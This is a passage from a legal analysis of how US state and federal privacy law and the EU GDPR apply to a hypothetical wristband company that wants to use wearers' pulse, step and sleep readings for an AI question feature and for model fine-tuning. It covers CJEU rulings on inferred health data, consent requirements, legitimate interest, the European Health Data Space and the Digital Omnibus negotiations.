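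Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act allows companies to collect or process sensitive data, including consumer health data, only where strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested, even if the consumer consents. It also bans the sale of such data outright. The law generally applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 Maryland consumers. The wristband company almost certainly falls below that threshold, but a company the size of Apple or Google could not rely on it. Nevada's law resembles Washington's but does not let individuals sue. It also covers only data that a company uses to identify someone's health status, so it may not cover a step count that the company never uses that way.

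### The federal bills and the case for them

Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. It would direct the health department, in consultation with the FTC, to write privacy, security and breach standards for health information that HIPAA does not cover, including data from apps and wearables. The bill fits Johnson's description of the one that a Senate committee advanced in August 2026. Under it, the wristband company's retail customers would gain federal protections that do not depend on what the company had promised them.

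The other proposal is narrower. In June 2026, lawmakers sought to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). A ban on sales alone would not stop a chatbot company from training its own model on the same data. Neither proposal had become law by December 2026.

Supporters of a federal rule point out that a wearer's protection now depends on which state she lives in. Rios, in *Digital Diagnosis*, counted 19 states with general privacy laws in early 2025, in addition to those with laws specific to health data, and argues that the differences between them impose heavy costs on companies and justify federal action. Geoghegan and Winters (2025), in *A Health Privacy ‘Check-Up’*, are more concerned with what companies do with the data. They write that people expect a tracker to score their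 sleep but do not expect its maker to pass the results to data brokers, advertisers or AI companies. Geoghegan and Winters want a law that limits collection to what a specific purpose requires, and cite Maryland's as a model.

Trade groups raised some of the objections when the FTC amended its breach rule. They warned of higher prices, less innovation, and so many notices that people would stop reading them. One argued that people expect less privacy from a fitness app they chose than from their doctor's records. These were arguments against the FTC's rule, and several of the groups said that Congress was the right body to act. Even Holyoak, in her dissent, described authority to protect sensitive personal information as "much-needed".

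Companies want a federal law to replace state laws rather than add another set of rules. The effect on wearers would depend on what the law contained. If Congress let device makers use data for their own operations, as HIPAA lets hospitals do, and overrode state law, a wearer in Texas would probably be better protected than now, but one in Washington could lose the right to refuse that use.

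## Deciding whether the GDPR applies and treats the readings as health data

The GDPR covers the readings of the company's 20,000 German wearers whether the band came from a hospital or a shop, so the company does not have to sort them by where they got the band, as it does with its American wearers. It first has to confirm that the GDPR applies to a company based outside Europe. It then has to decide whether the readings are health data, because Article 9 forbids using health data unless a listed exception applies.

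### When the GDPR reaches a US company

Suppose the wristband company has all its offices and servers in the United States. Under Article 3, the GDPR still applies if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU, paid or free, or monitors their behaviour there. The company ships bands to Germany, charges in euros and tracks its customers' sleep, so it does both.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, discusses a very similar company in its *Guidelines 3/2018* (2019). A US firm's app records sleep, weight, blood pressure and heartbeat and gives daily advice, and the firm stores the data with a US cloud provider. If people in the EU use the app, the GDPR applies to the firm and also to the cloud provider, because the provider's work relates to the firm's monitoring. By the same reasoning, the model provider in plan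 (a), the question-answering feature, comes under the GDPR when it answers a German wearer's question, even if it has no European customers.

The European Data Protection Board said in its draft guidelines that tracking people through wearables can count as monitoring, according to HSF Kramer's *EDPB finally issues draft guidelines on GDPR extra-territoriality* (2018). The board's list of monitoring activities includes online health analytics and regular reporting on a person's health, as BDK Advokati's *When does GDPR apply to a non-EU entity* notes. A company outside the EU that is subject to the GDPR because of such monitoring must normally appoint a representative in the EU.

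Whether the GDPR protects a customer depends on location, not nationality. An American who lives in Berlin and bought the band there has GDPR rights, while a German citizen who lives in Chicago and bought it there has none against this company. Visitors are harder to classify. If an American customer spends two weeks in Berlin, his sleep there is behaviour in the EU, but HSF Kramer's *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra-territoriality* (2019) reports that the final guidelines require a company to target people in the EU intentionally. The company sold him the band for use at home, so the GDPR probably does not cover those two weeks.

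The board applies Article 3 to each processing activity, not to a company as a whole. Selling bands in Germany therefore does not bring the 40,000 American wearers' readings under the GDPR. Opening an office in Munich could do so, because the GDPR covers processing in the context of an EU office's activities wherever the people concerned live. Plan (b), the fine-tuning, would mix both groups' readings in one training set, and the GDPR would apply to the use of the German wearers' readings. The company would have a weak argument that training a model for sale only in the United States is unrelated to its German business, since it got those readings by monitoring people in Germany.

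### A wearer's own use of a chatbot

Article 2(2)(c) exempts what an individual does with personal data in the course of a purely personal or household activity. A wearer who pastes a month of sleep scores into a chatbot to find out why she is tired is almost certainly exempt. A man who pastes in his father's glucose readings to help him plan meals is probably exempt too.

Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, limits the exemption to activities with no connection to professional or commercial work. A personal trainer who pastes in a client's readings is therefore not exempt. The exemption also does not cover publishing readings to the world. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had written on a web page about her colleagues that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU)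 held that the equivalent exemption in the older law did not apply, because an indefinite number of people could read the page.

The wearer's exemption does not cover the chatbot's provider. Under Recital 18, the GDPR applies to companies that supply the means for processing data for personal use. A wearer who pastes her sleep scores into the chatbot has no GDPR duties, but a provider that serves people in the EU has duties as soon as it receives the scores. If she runs the model on her own computer, as HiMe's developers propose, no provider receives the scores and the GDPR may not apply to anyone for that use.

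### The definition of health data

Article 4(15) defines data concerning health as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health, including the provision of health care services, "which reveal information about his or her ...". Under Recital 35, that status may be past, current or future, and the source of the information is irrelevant. The recital's examples include disease risk and a person's physiological or biomedical state.

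A pulse reading from a consumer fitness band can be health data, just as one from a hospital monitor can. This is true even if the wearer is healthy, because a normal heart rhythm is also information about health status.

Article 4(15) treats data as health data only if they reveal something about a person's health status, and "reveal" is hard to interpret. A single pulse reading of 72 beats per minute, from a person of unknown age who may have just climbed the stairs, reveals very little. Read literally, recital 35 would cover every pulse reading, because a pulse is part of anyone's physiological state, but a recital only helps to interpret an article.

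### The regulators' 2015 test for apps and devices

In February 2015 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, sent the European Commission a letter on when lifestyle apps handle health data. The directive then in force did not clearly define the term, as National Law Review's *Article 29 Working Party Clarifies ‘Health Data” in the Wellbeing App Context* explains. The Working Party recognised three categories, which Inside Privacy's *Article 29 Working Party clarifies scope of health data in apps* sets out:

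- Data that are clearly medical, especially those that a professional generates in a medical setting.
- Raw sensor data from which someone can draw a conclusion about a person's health or health risk, using the data alone or in combination with other data.
- Conclusions about a person's health or health risk, whether or not they are reliable.

Most disputes about wearables concern the second category. According to Pinsent Masons (2015), the Working Party warned that raw data with little effect on privacy "can quickly change into health data" once someone can use the whole set to determine a person's health. It also required a demonstrable relationship between the data and the capacity to determine something about health. Its example of data that don't meet this requirement was the step count from an app that tracks a single walk, with no medical context and no way to combine the count with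 other data (Hunton & Williams, *Article 29 Working Party Clarifications on the Scope of Health Data*, 2015).

The test is older than the GDPR and does not bind courts, but regulators kept using it. In June 2016 the industry submitted a draft code of conduct for health apps that would count data as health data only if they had a clear and close link to health. The Article 29 Working Party (2017) replied the following April, questioning that threshold and telling the drafters to follow the GDPR's definition and the 2015 letter.

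Figures that a wearable computes can count as health data, as a Finnish case shows. The Finnish Data Protection Ombudsman (2024) considered six complaints against a maker of heart-rate monitors. Customers had to tick a box agreeing that the company could process sensitive data "such as heart rate". According to the EDPB, the company was fined €122,000 because it asked for consent to use health data in general without specifying that this included body mass index and maximal oxygen uptake, a measure of fitness. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, so a company can hold health data without any medical sensor.

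### Three cases on inferred data

The CJEU has never ruled on wearables, but it has decided three cases about ordinary-looking data from which others could infer something sensitive. Each ruling goes further than the one before.

The first, C-184/20, came from Lithuania. An anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. One head who failed to file a declaration challenged the commission's decision against him. The Lithuanian court asked whether publishing a partner's name counted as processing special category data, since readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it.

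The CJEU held in August 2022 that Article 9 covers data that discloses sensitive information indirectly. The wording had left this unclear because the article refers to data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had observed that "concerning" seems to imply a more direct link. The Court refused to treat the two groups differently. It noted that the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and reasoned that excluding indirect disclosures would undermine the protection Article 9 is meant to give.

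The Court relied on the definition of health data, so its reasoning applies directly to sensor readings, but this does not necessarily make a step count health data. A partner's name allows a direct and usually correct inference about sexual orientation, whereas 6,200 steps in one day support no conclusion about health. The Court did not have to decide how weak an inference can be and still count. The ruling affects publication more immediately. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* notes that people could now object when someone publishes information online from which others can infer sensitive facts. This could include a fitness app's public leaderboard that shows a daily runner has stopped moving for a month.

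The second case, C-252/21, concerned Facebook's owner, Meta, which collected data on users' visits to other websites and apps, linked the data to their Facebook accounts and used it. Some of those sites related to sensitive subjects. Germany's competition authority prohibited the practice in 2019, and Meta challenged the decision in court.

In July 2023 the CJEU held that processing personal data counts as processing special category data if it allows sensitive information about anyone to be revealed. It does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it, because the Court reasoned that such processing creates serious risks for people whatever its purpose. A fitness band maker therefore cannot avoid this classification by arguing that it collects pulse readings only to count calories, or that its sleep algorithm is too crude to detect an illness.

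The Court also left it to the German court to check whether the data "actually allow" sensitive information to be revealed, so a theoretical possibility may not be enough. It further held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at collection, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. A step count that arrives in the same file as a glucose trace could therefore fall under Article 9. The wristband company could probably separate its readings, since it stores each type under its own label, but that would help only if it used the step counts separately from the other readings.

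The third case, C-21/23, began as a dispute between two German pharmacists. One sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon. The other sued under unfair-competition law, arguing that the seller needed customers' consent to use their order details, which included name, delivery address and choice of medicine. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024) advised that such orders were not health data if they supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the customer's health. For example, someone who buys a painkiller may be buying it for a relative or to keep in the cupboard.

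The CJEU ruled in October 2024 that the orders were health data because they were "capable of revealing" a person's health status through deduction or by combining pieces of information. An order links an identifiable person to a medicine and so to what the medicine treats. The customer was only probably the person who would take the medicine, but the Court reasoned that requiring certainty, or treating prescription and non-prescription medicines differently, would weaken the GDPR's protection.

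Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR* emphasises the link between a product, its medical use and a person. Anyone can look up what a medicine is for, but not what 3,000 steps a day means. The wearer may have a bad knee, have a new desk job or often leave the band in a drawer. The judgment makes it much easier to classify a reading as health data when its medical meaning is known, but leaves more doubt about a reading with many innocent explanations.

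The Court also held that national law may let a company sue a competitor for breaking the GDPR. A rival band maker could therefore sue the wristband company in Germany over how it classifies its readings, even if no wearer had complained and no regulator had investigated.

### Five readings classified

A single day's step count is probably not health data if the holder has nothing else. A supermarket app that gives a coupon to anyone who walks 10,000 steps, and receives only today's total, is similar to the Working Party's example of a single walk. The answer would change if the total came from a programme for people recovering from heart surgery, because membership already reveals something about the person's health. The wristband company also differs from the supermarket because it holds each day's total alongside the wearer's age, pulse and sleep data.

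Two years of a person's daily step counts and weight readings are almost certainly health data. If a wearer goes from 9,000 steps a day to 3,000 and loses 12 kilograms over the same six months, anyone who sees the record would suspect an illness. Most records will contain nothing so dramatic, but a stable weight and steady activity also reveal something about a person's health.

Whether resting heart rate counts as health data depends on how much of it the company holds. In the 2015 letter, the Working Party thought that a single pulse reading, with no age or sex attached and no extreme value, would not usually permit a conclusion about health. It thought that readings over time could, because they can point to a disorder such as an irregular heartbeat. Recital 35's reference to physiological state arguably makes even a single reading health data. The company has little reason to dispute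 this, because its band computes a resting heart rate every day and stores it under an account with the wearer's age, and such a series is health data on either view.

A glucose trace is the easiest of the five to classify as health data. It comes from a medical device, it measures body chemistry, and doctors use it to manage diabetes. It is still health data when a healthy person wears the sensor to see how breakfast affects her, because the trace suggests that she does not have diabetes.

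A "stress score" of 78 out of 100 is a conclusion about the wearer's physical or mental state, usually computed from small changes in the time between heartbeats. It therefore fits the Working Party's third category, even though it looks less medical and a company might present it as entertainment. Reliability is irrelevant to that category, and the CJEU has since held that accuracy and purpose do not matter. The best counter-argument is that everyday stress, like being busy, is not a matter of health, but a regulator is unlikely to accept this for a score that a device computes from heartbeats.

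A language model's answers can also be health data. If a German wearer asks why she slept badly and the model replies that the pattern could indicate sleep apnoea, the reply is health data because it is a conclusion about her health, even if it is wrong. The company therefore has to protect the stored answers as well as the readings.

### Whether all sensor data are now health data

The 2015 test was based on the assumption that many simple measurements reveal little about health. That assumption is less reliable now that Google's SensorFM, described in the first section, has predicted conditions such as hypertension and diabetes from ordinary watch data. If a model can infer illness from almost any long series of readings, the law needs to specify whether the series is health data for everyone who holds it or only for those who have such a model and intend to use it.

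On the broad interpretation, the data are health data whoever holds them. The CJEU's phrase "capable of revealing" supports this, as does its view that purpose is irrelevant and probability is enough. There is also a practical argument, because a company that never looks for illness may sell its records, go bankrupt or lose them to hackers, and the next holder may look. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, also wants strong protection for sensitive facts that companies infer, as well as for those that people state.

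Under such a rule, every maker of a step counter would need an Article 9 exception for its European users, which in practice often means asking for explicit consent. A step log that a running club stored in 2022 might become health data in 2026, without the club doing anything, because a laboratory elsewhere had released a better model. The rule would also be difficult to confine to sensors, since grocery orders and typing speed can point to illness too. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a commentary on the pharmacy case, raises the question of what limits remain on the idea of sensitive data, and HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* criticises the Court's "extremely broad interpretation" of Article 9.

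On the narrow reading, whether data counts as health data depends on the controller's aims and capabilities. The running club's log would not be health data, but the same log would be if a company with a diagnostic model held it. Szpunar's opinion is the closest anyone at the Court has come to this view, although he was concerned with how firm the conclusion was rather than who could draw it. The narrow reading would spare small organisations much work. It would also give companies a reason not to examine their data, and a wearer could not tell from the data alone which protection she had.

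The part about purpose is hard to defend after the Facebook and pharmacy judgments, which explicitly reject it. The part about means has better support, since the Court told the German judges to check what Meta's data could actually reveal, and the Working Party wanted a demonstrable relationship between data and health. Although no court has adopted it, a position between the two interpretations seems to fit the cases best. It would treat a sensor reading as health data if that kind of reading has a demonstrated link to health, and if the holder or someone likely to receive the data could realistically draw a conclusion about the person's health from it.

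Under it, SensorFM's results would be weaker evidence than they first seem. The model combined several sensors, so its success does not show that someone could infer hypertension from step counts alone. On a few targets it did no better than demographic details, which suggests that the readings added little there to what could be inferred from a person's age and sex.

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments still under negotiation, would not settle the dispute. Its proposed Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for special category data that appear incidentally in AI training, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supports the change. EDRi opposes it because companies could leave sensitive data in an AI system whenever removing them would take disproportionate effort. The exception might help a developer whose web-scraped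 text happens to mention people's illnesses. It would do little for plan (b), because the company would deliberately put pulse and sleep readings into the training set.

The wristband company should treat its German wearers' records as health data for both plans, because weeks of pulse and sleep readings linked to a named account qualify under either the broad or the narrow interpretation. Even if the company fine-tuned on steps alone, Article 9 would apply from the start under the broad interpretation. The narrow one might allow the company to begin outside Article 9, but if the finished model could give useful health advice from a wearer's steps, the company would have shown that the steps reveal her health.

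## Finding a lawful ground under the GDPR: consent and its alternatives

Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR apply to both of the company's plans because the German wearers' records are health data. Article 6 requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and Article 9 bans the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The CJEU confirmed in December 2023 that a controller needs both a basis and an exception (C-667/21). The case concerned a German medical service that had assessed whether one of its own employees was fit for work.

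Article 6 lists six bases: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Companies often prefer contract or legitimate interests, because neither requires them to ask permission. Article 9(2) has no exception for either. Its exceptions cover explicit consent and particular situations such as employment law, legal claims, health care, public health and research.

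The contract ground in Article 6, like Washington's necessity test, covers only processing that the requested service needs. It could therefore support plan (a), the question-answering feature, but not plan (b), the fine-tuning. For plan (a), the company would still need an Article 9 exception, which in practice means the wearer's explicit consent. Fines for breaching either article can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

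### What explicit consent requires

Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. For health data it must also be explicit. The EDPB explained in its 2020 guidelines on consent that this means an express statement, such as ticking an empty box beside a sentence that describes the use. Continuing to use the app or leaving a pre-ticked box alone is not enough. In Germany, a parent must give or authorise the consent for wearers under 16.

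A wearer who consents to a sleep score allows the company to calculate it from her readings and show her the result. Using the same readings to train a product for other people is a different purpose, so her consent does not cover it. The Finnish fine against the maker of heart-rate monitors shows how strictly regulators apply the requirement that consent be specific.

The Fitbit consent wording behind Google's research covers developing new health and wellness products and services, and is probably too general for plan (b) in Germany. Google could point to recital 33, which lets people consent to whole areas of scientific research when a researcher cannot yet describe the exact purpose. The recital is of little use to the wristband company because the company can describe its purpose exactly.

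For consent to be informed, the wearer must know at least who will use her readings, which readings they will use, for what purpose, and that she can withdraw her consent. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the request for consent must name every controller that will rely on it, but need not name processors. If the model provider in plan (a) keeps prompts to improve its own model, it is a controller for that use, and the wearer must agree to that company using them for that purpose.

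Consent is freely given only if the wearer can refuse without being penalized. Under Article 7(4), the main question is whether a company has made a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service does not need. The EDPB gives the example of an airline that asks a disabled passenger for health details to arrange assistance. If she refuses, the airline may withhold the assistance because it cannot arrange it without knowing what she needs. By the same logic, the wristband company may switch off the question feature for wearers who refuse to share their readings with the model, but it may not switch off that feature or the wristband for wearers who refuse to let their readings be used for training.

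It is harder to judge whether consent is free when a company offers a financial incentive. The GDPR does not forbid every incentive, and a month's free subscription for people who let the company train on their data might be acceptable. A discount so large that refusing consent amounts to a penalty would not be. In either case, the company has to prove that the choice was free.

A wearer may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. If she agreed by ticking a box in the app, the company cannot make her write a letter to withdraw. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, but the company must stop using her readings for the purpose she had agreed to, and usually must delete those it held only for that purpose. According to the EDPB, it also cannot continue by switching to another legal basis, because it would have misled her about how much control she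 had.

### Two consents for the wristband

The company should ask for plan (a) when a wearer first opens the question feature. The wording could be:

> When I ask a question, the company may send up to 30 days of my pulse, movement and sleep readings to [provider] in the United States, whose AI model will write the answer. These readings are information about my health. The provider may use them only to answer me and will delete them within [number] days. I can turn this off in Settings. My band will still record and score my sleep.

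The request for plan (b) needs its own screen and its own empty box:

> The company may use my pulse, movement and sleep readings from [date] to [date] to train an AI model that will advise other wearers. These readings are information about my health. My wristband and the question feature will work the same if I say no. I can change my mind in Settings. The company will then take my readings out of the training set and leave them out of any later training. [What will happen to a model it has already trained.]

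The company should complete the final bracket before anyone ticks the box, and what it can truthfully write there depends on whether the finished model still contains personal data. A wearer can consent now to future training on the two years of readings that already exist, but her consent cannot make earlier training lawful. The company also has to be able to prove each consent, so it should store the exact wording, the wearer's choice and the time.

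For plan (b), the company must leave out anyone who ignores the consent request. If 6,000 of the 20,000 German wearers agreed, it could train only on data from those 6,000. They would probably not be a random sample, because people who volunteer their sleep records may be fitter, younger or more worried about their sleep than the rest. A model tuned on them could give everyone else worse advice. These are good reasons to want an alternative to consent, but they do not give the company another lawful ground.

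### Research, care and compatible reuse

Article 9(2)(j) permits the use of health data when necessary for scientific research, but only on the basis of EU or national law and with the safeguards that Article 89 requires, such as using pseudonymised data where possible. In Germany, section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act provides this basis by allowing research on health data without consent if the controller's interest in the research substantially outweighs the person's interest in preventing it. The researcher must anonymise the data as soon as the research allows. A German act of 2024 makes it easier for hospitals and other care institutions to reuse their own records, but a wristband maker does not count as a care institution.

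It is doubtful whether plan (b) counts as scientific research. Recital 159 helps the company, because under it the term should be interpreted broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. Member state governments have been trying to agree on a definition in the Council of the EU. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), lists autonomy, ethical standards, a systematic method, verifiable results and a contribution to knowledge and public well-being. Its draft from June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would let researchers pursue commercial aims as well.

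A study of whether wrist data can predict poor sleep, with a protocol, ethical review and published results, could count as research even if the company paid for it, but tuning a product feature and keeping the results secret probably would not. If the company later wanted to sell the model from the study, it would need to check that the sale was still within the research purpose, even if it had called the whole project research.

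The exception in Article 9(2)(h) covers preventive medicine, diagnosis and treatment. The use must rest on EU or national law or on a contract with a health professional, and someone bound by professional secrecy must carry it out or be responsible for it. A German cardiologist could use this exception to have software analyse a patient's heart rhythm. The wristband company employs no one who treats its German customers, so it cannot use the exception for plan (a). Even a hospital would struggle to justify plan (b) this way, because training a general product does not treat the patients whose readings are used.

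Article 6(4) lets a controller reuse data for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one, provided it did not collect the data on the basis of consent. To judge compatibility, the controller has to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, the consequences for the person, and the safeguards. Research generally counts as compatible. The company cannot rely on this test, however, because it needs consent for the original readings. Someone who agreed to one purpose should not find that the company has added another by its own assessment. Even a compatible use would need its own exception under Article 9.

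### Legitimate interest

Legitimate interest is the basis that AI developers most often use for training. The EDPB explained how to test it in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The test has three steps:

1. The controller must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real at the time, not speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational assistant and detecting fraud.
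2. The use must be necessary for that interest, which means that the controller could not achieve the same result in a way that intrudes less.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the controller's interest. This depends partly on what they could reasonably expect, and safeguards such as an easy opt-out can tip the balance.

Plan (b) would pass the first step, because building a better sleep coach is a lawful and definite aim. The second step is harder to pass, because the company would not need the other 14,000 people's data if a model tuned on 6,000 volunteers worked about as well as one tuned on all 20,000 Germans. At the third step, the company could point to the benefit for wearers and offer everyone an opt-out before training starts. But the readings are intimate, the company collected them day and night, and people who bought a band two years ago to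 track their sleep had little reason to expect this use.

A company that passes all three steps satisfies only Article 6. Legitimate interest is not among the exceptions in Article 9(2), and the EDPB did not analyse special category data in its opinion, beyond reminding controllers that the ban applies. The ban would add almost nothing for private companies if the balancing test were enough for health data, because they already have to pass that test for ordinary data.

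### Meta in Cologne and the Irish regulator

A German court has nevertheless allowed AI training on data that included sensitive information. Meta announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it, and the court refused on 23 May (case 15 UKl 2/25). The court accepted legitimate interest as the basis under Article 6, noting that Meta would use only public posts, remove identifiers such as full names and email addresses, and let users object.

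The court accepted that the posts would include special category data. When a user writes publicly about her own illness, Article 9(2)(e) applies, because she has manifestly made the information public. That exception does not cover a friend whose illness she mentions. The court held that, for people like the friend, Article 9's ban on processing such data takes effect only when they ask Meta to remove the information. It took this from the CJEU's 2019 ruling on search engines, C-136/17, and gave weight to the fact that Meta was not looking for sensitive data.

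That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's 2023 Meta ruling, which held that it does not matter whether a company is trying to obtain sensitive information. The Cologne court was also deciding an urgent application after only a summary examination, and it did not refer the point to the CJEU. A court hearing the full case may reach a different conclusion.

The wristband company could not rely on it in any event, because its wearers have not published their readings. The company also cannot say it collected the sensitive data incidentally, since its device is designed to measure pulse and sleep, and the company wants to train on those measurements.

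Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, followed talks with several of these companies about assistants that connect to users' email, messages and health apps. The regulator told the companies that they may not use special category data for training "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", and several promised not to use such data for training at all. The regulator also said that training on private messages does not comply with the GDPR.

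The statement is not a formal decision, and the regulator did not name the companies or explain what full compliance would involve. For readings from a consumer device, full compliance would most likely require explicit consent. The regulator also reminded people that they can opt out of training. An opt-out can support a company's case for legitimate interest, but it cannot replace explicit consent, which requires people to opt in.

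### The European Health Data Space

From 2029, EU Regulation 2025/327 will let companies and researchers train AI models on health data without asking each person for consent. The regulation created the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health records for treatment and reusing them in research and policy. It came into force in March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027, but most of the rules on reuse, including those for data from wellness apps, apply from 26 March 2029. The rules for some other data, such as genetic data, apply from 2031.

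The regulation requires "health data holders" to make their data available for reuse. These include hospitals and companies that make wellness apps, so the wristband company would be one, unless it had fewer than ten employees and a turnover of no more than €2 million.

Someone who wants to use the data applies to a national health data access body for a permit, describing the data and the purpose. The permitted purposes include scientific research related to health or care, which expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms. The regulation prohibits using the data for advertising or for decisions that would harm people, such as raising their insurance premiums. If the body grants the permit, the data holder supplies the data and the applicant works on them inside a secure computing environment. The applicant receives anonymous data, or pseudonymised data if the applicant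 can show that anonymous data would not be sufficient. Only results that contain no personal data may be taken out, so a model could leave the environment only if no personal data remained in it.

Wearers' consent is not required, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason. Permits issued after they opt out will generally exclude their data. Member states may make exceptions to the opt-out for certain uses in the public interest, such as responding to a serious health threat.

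The regulation supplies the law that the Article 9 exceptions for research and public health require, but the applicant must still show a basis under Article 6. A private company can use legitimate interest as that basis. This is enough for health data only because a separate law, with its own permits and limits, satisfies Article 9.

From 2029, a rival with a permit could train a model on readings from the wristband company's German wearers who never consented to training, while the company itself would still need explicit consent to train on its own copy. The company could presumably apply for a permit too, but it would have to show that it was doing health research with some benefit to patients, professionals or other users, and a sleep score with more commentary might not qualify.

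### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would change how Articles 6 and 9 apply to AI. A new Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have to show necessity, pass a balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. A new Article 9(2)(k) would permit some sensitive data in AI systems where a company could not feasibly remove the data.

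The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 11 February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they objected to a separate plan to narrow the definition of personal data. By April, the Council of the EU had moved towards the regulators' views. It limited the exception for sensitive data to "incidental and residual" processing, which it described as in line with their opinion.

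The April text dropped Article 88c. Regulators had already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, so the Council's Cypriot presidency concluded that the article "does not bring any added value or further legal certainty". The presidency added that an unconditional right to object would be difficult to implement in AI systems. Several governments also objected to singling out one technology in a law meant to apply to all technologies. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled.

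*AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reports that a draft of 21 May contained new wording on legitimate interest. The June draft kept the wording in the recitals. Ireland took over the presidency in July, and a leaked draft from September moved it back into the articles, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October and published it the next day as document ST 14756/26.

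#### What the Council agreed

Under the Council's Article 88bis, a company could process personal data to develop or operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The German trade publication KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to AI processing whatever its legal basis. That right is weaker than the one the Commission proposed, because a person ordinarily has to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue.

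The exception for special category data is narrower. It covers only residual amounts in the training data that the company did not collect deliberately. If the company finds such data, it must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

The Council of the EU's June draft gives more detail on the limits than reports of the October text do. A company could use the exception only if it did not need sensitive data for its purpose and had taken steps to avoid them, for instance by filtering at collection. If it needed them, it would have to use one of the existing exceptions in Article 9(2).

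Plan (b) fails each of these conditions because the company would include the readings deliberately and needs them. A sleep coach trained without sleep data would be useless. If the duty to delete applied, the company would have to erase the data it had assembled for training.

The June wording would not help plan (a) either, because it excludes sensitive data that someone provides directly to an AI system in use, such as a wearer's 30 days of readings in a prompt. The exception could still cover sensor data in other settings. For example, if a developer trained a chatbot on public web text that included a runner's blog with a week of heart rates, those heart rates might be incidental. A sensor maker's own readings will rarely be incidental.

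#### noyb's objection and the Council's answer

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that Article 88bis would let AI companies' commercial interests generally prevail over people's rights, so companies could use decades-old chats, as well as data about people who have never been their customers. It also argues that the Council's safeguards add nothing, because Article 21 on objections and Article 24 on a controller's general duties already apply.

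The claim that AI processing would become automatically lawful seems too strong if KIberblick is right that the balancing test survives. noyb's point about the safeguards is better, because Article 21 already applies to a company that relies on legitimate interest, so mentioning it again adds little. A specific article could also influence how regulators and judges apply the balancing test, even if the test stays formally the same. The Council's April note makes that concern harder to dismiss, since there would have been little reason to bring the article back if it added nothing.

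The Irish presidency's spokesperson told The Brussels Times that the package would cut administrative burdens "while fully upholding data privacy and fundamental rights of citizens". Helen McEntee, Ireland's foreign minister, said that it would maintain high standards of privacy, according to White. These general assurances do not answer noyb's argument about Articles 21 and 24. The June draft implies the best legal answer by stating that all the other conditions of legitimate interest continue to apply.

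On the AI clause, Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real personal data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia thought the clause breached the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. noyb names Germany as a supporter of the clause, but Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole. Germany objected mainly to other parts of the package. It wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and a prior assessment of the cookie rules' effects, according to KIberblick and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

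#### Parliament's timetable

The Council's position is not law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the two can negotiate a final text with the Commission only after that. In March 2026, the heads of government asked for agreement by the end of that year.

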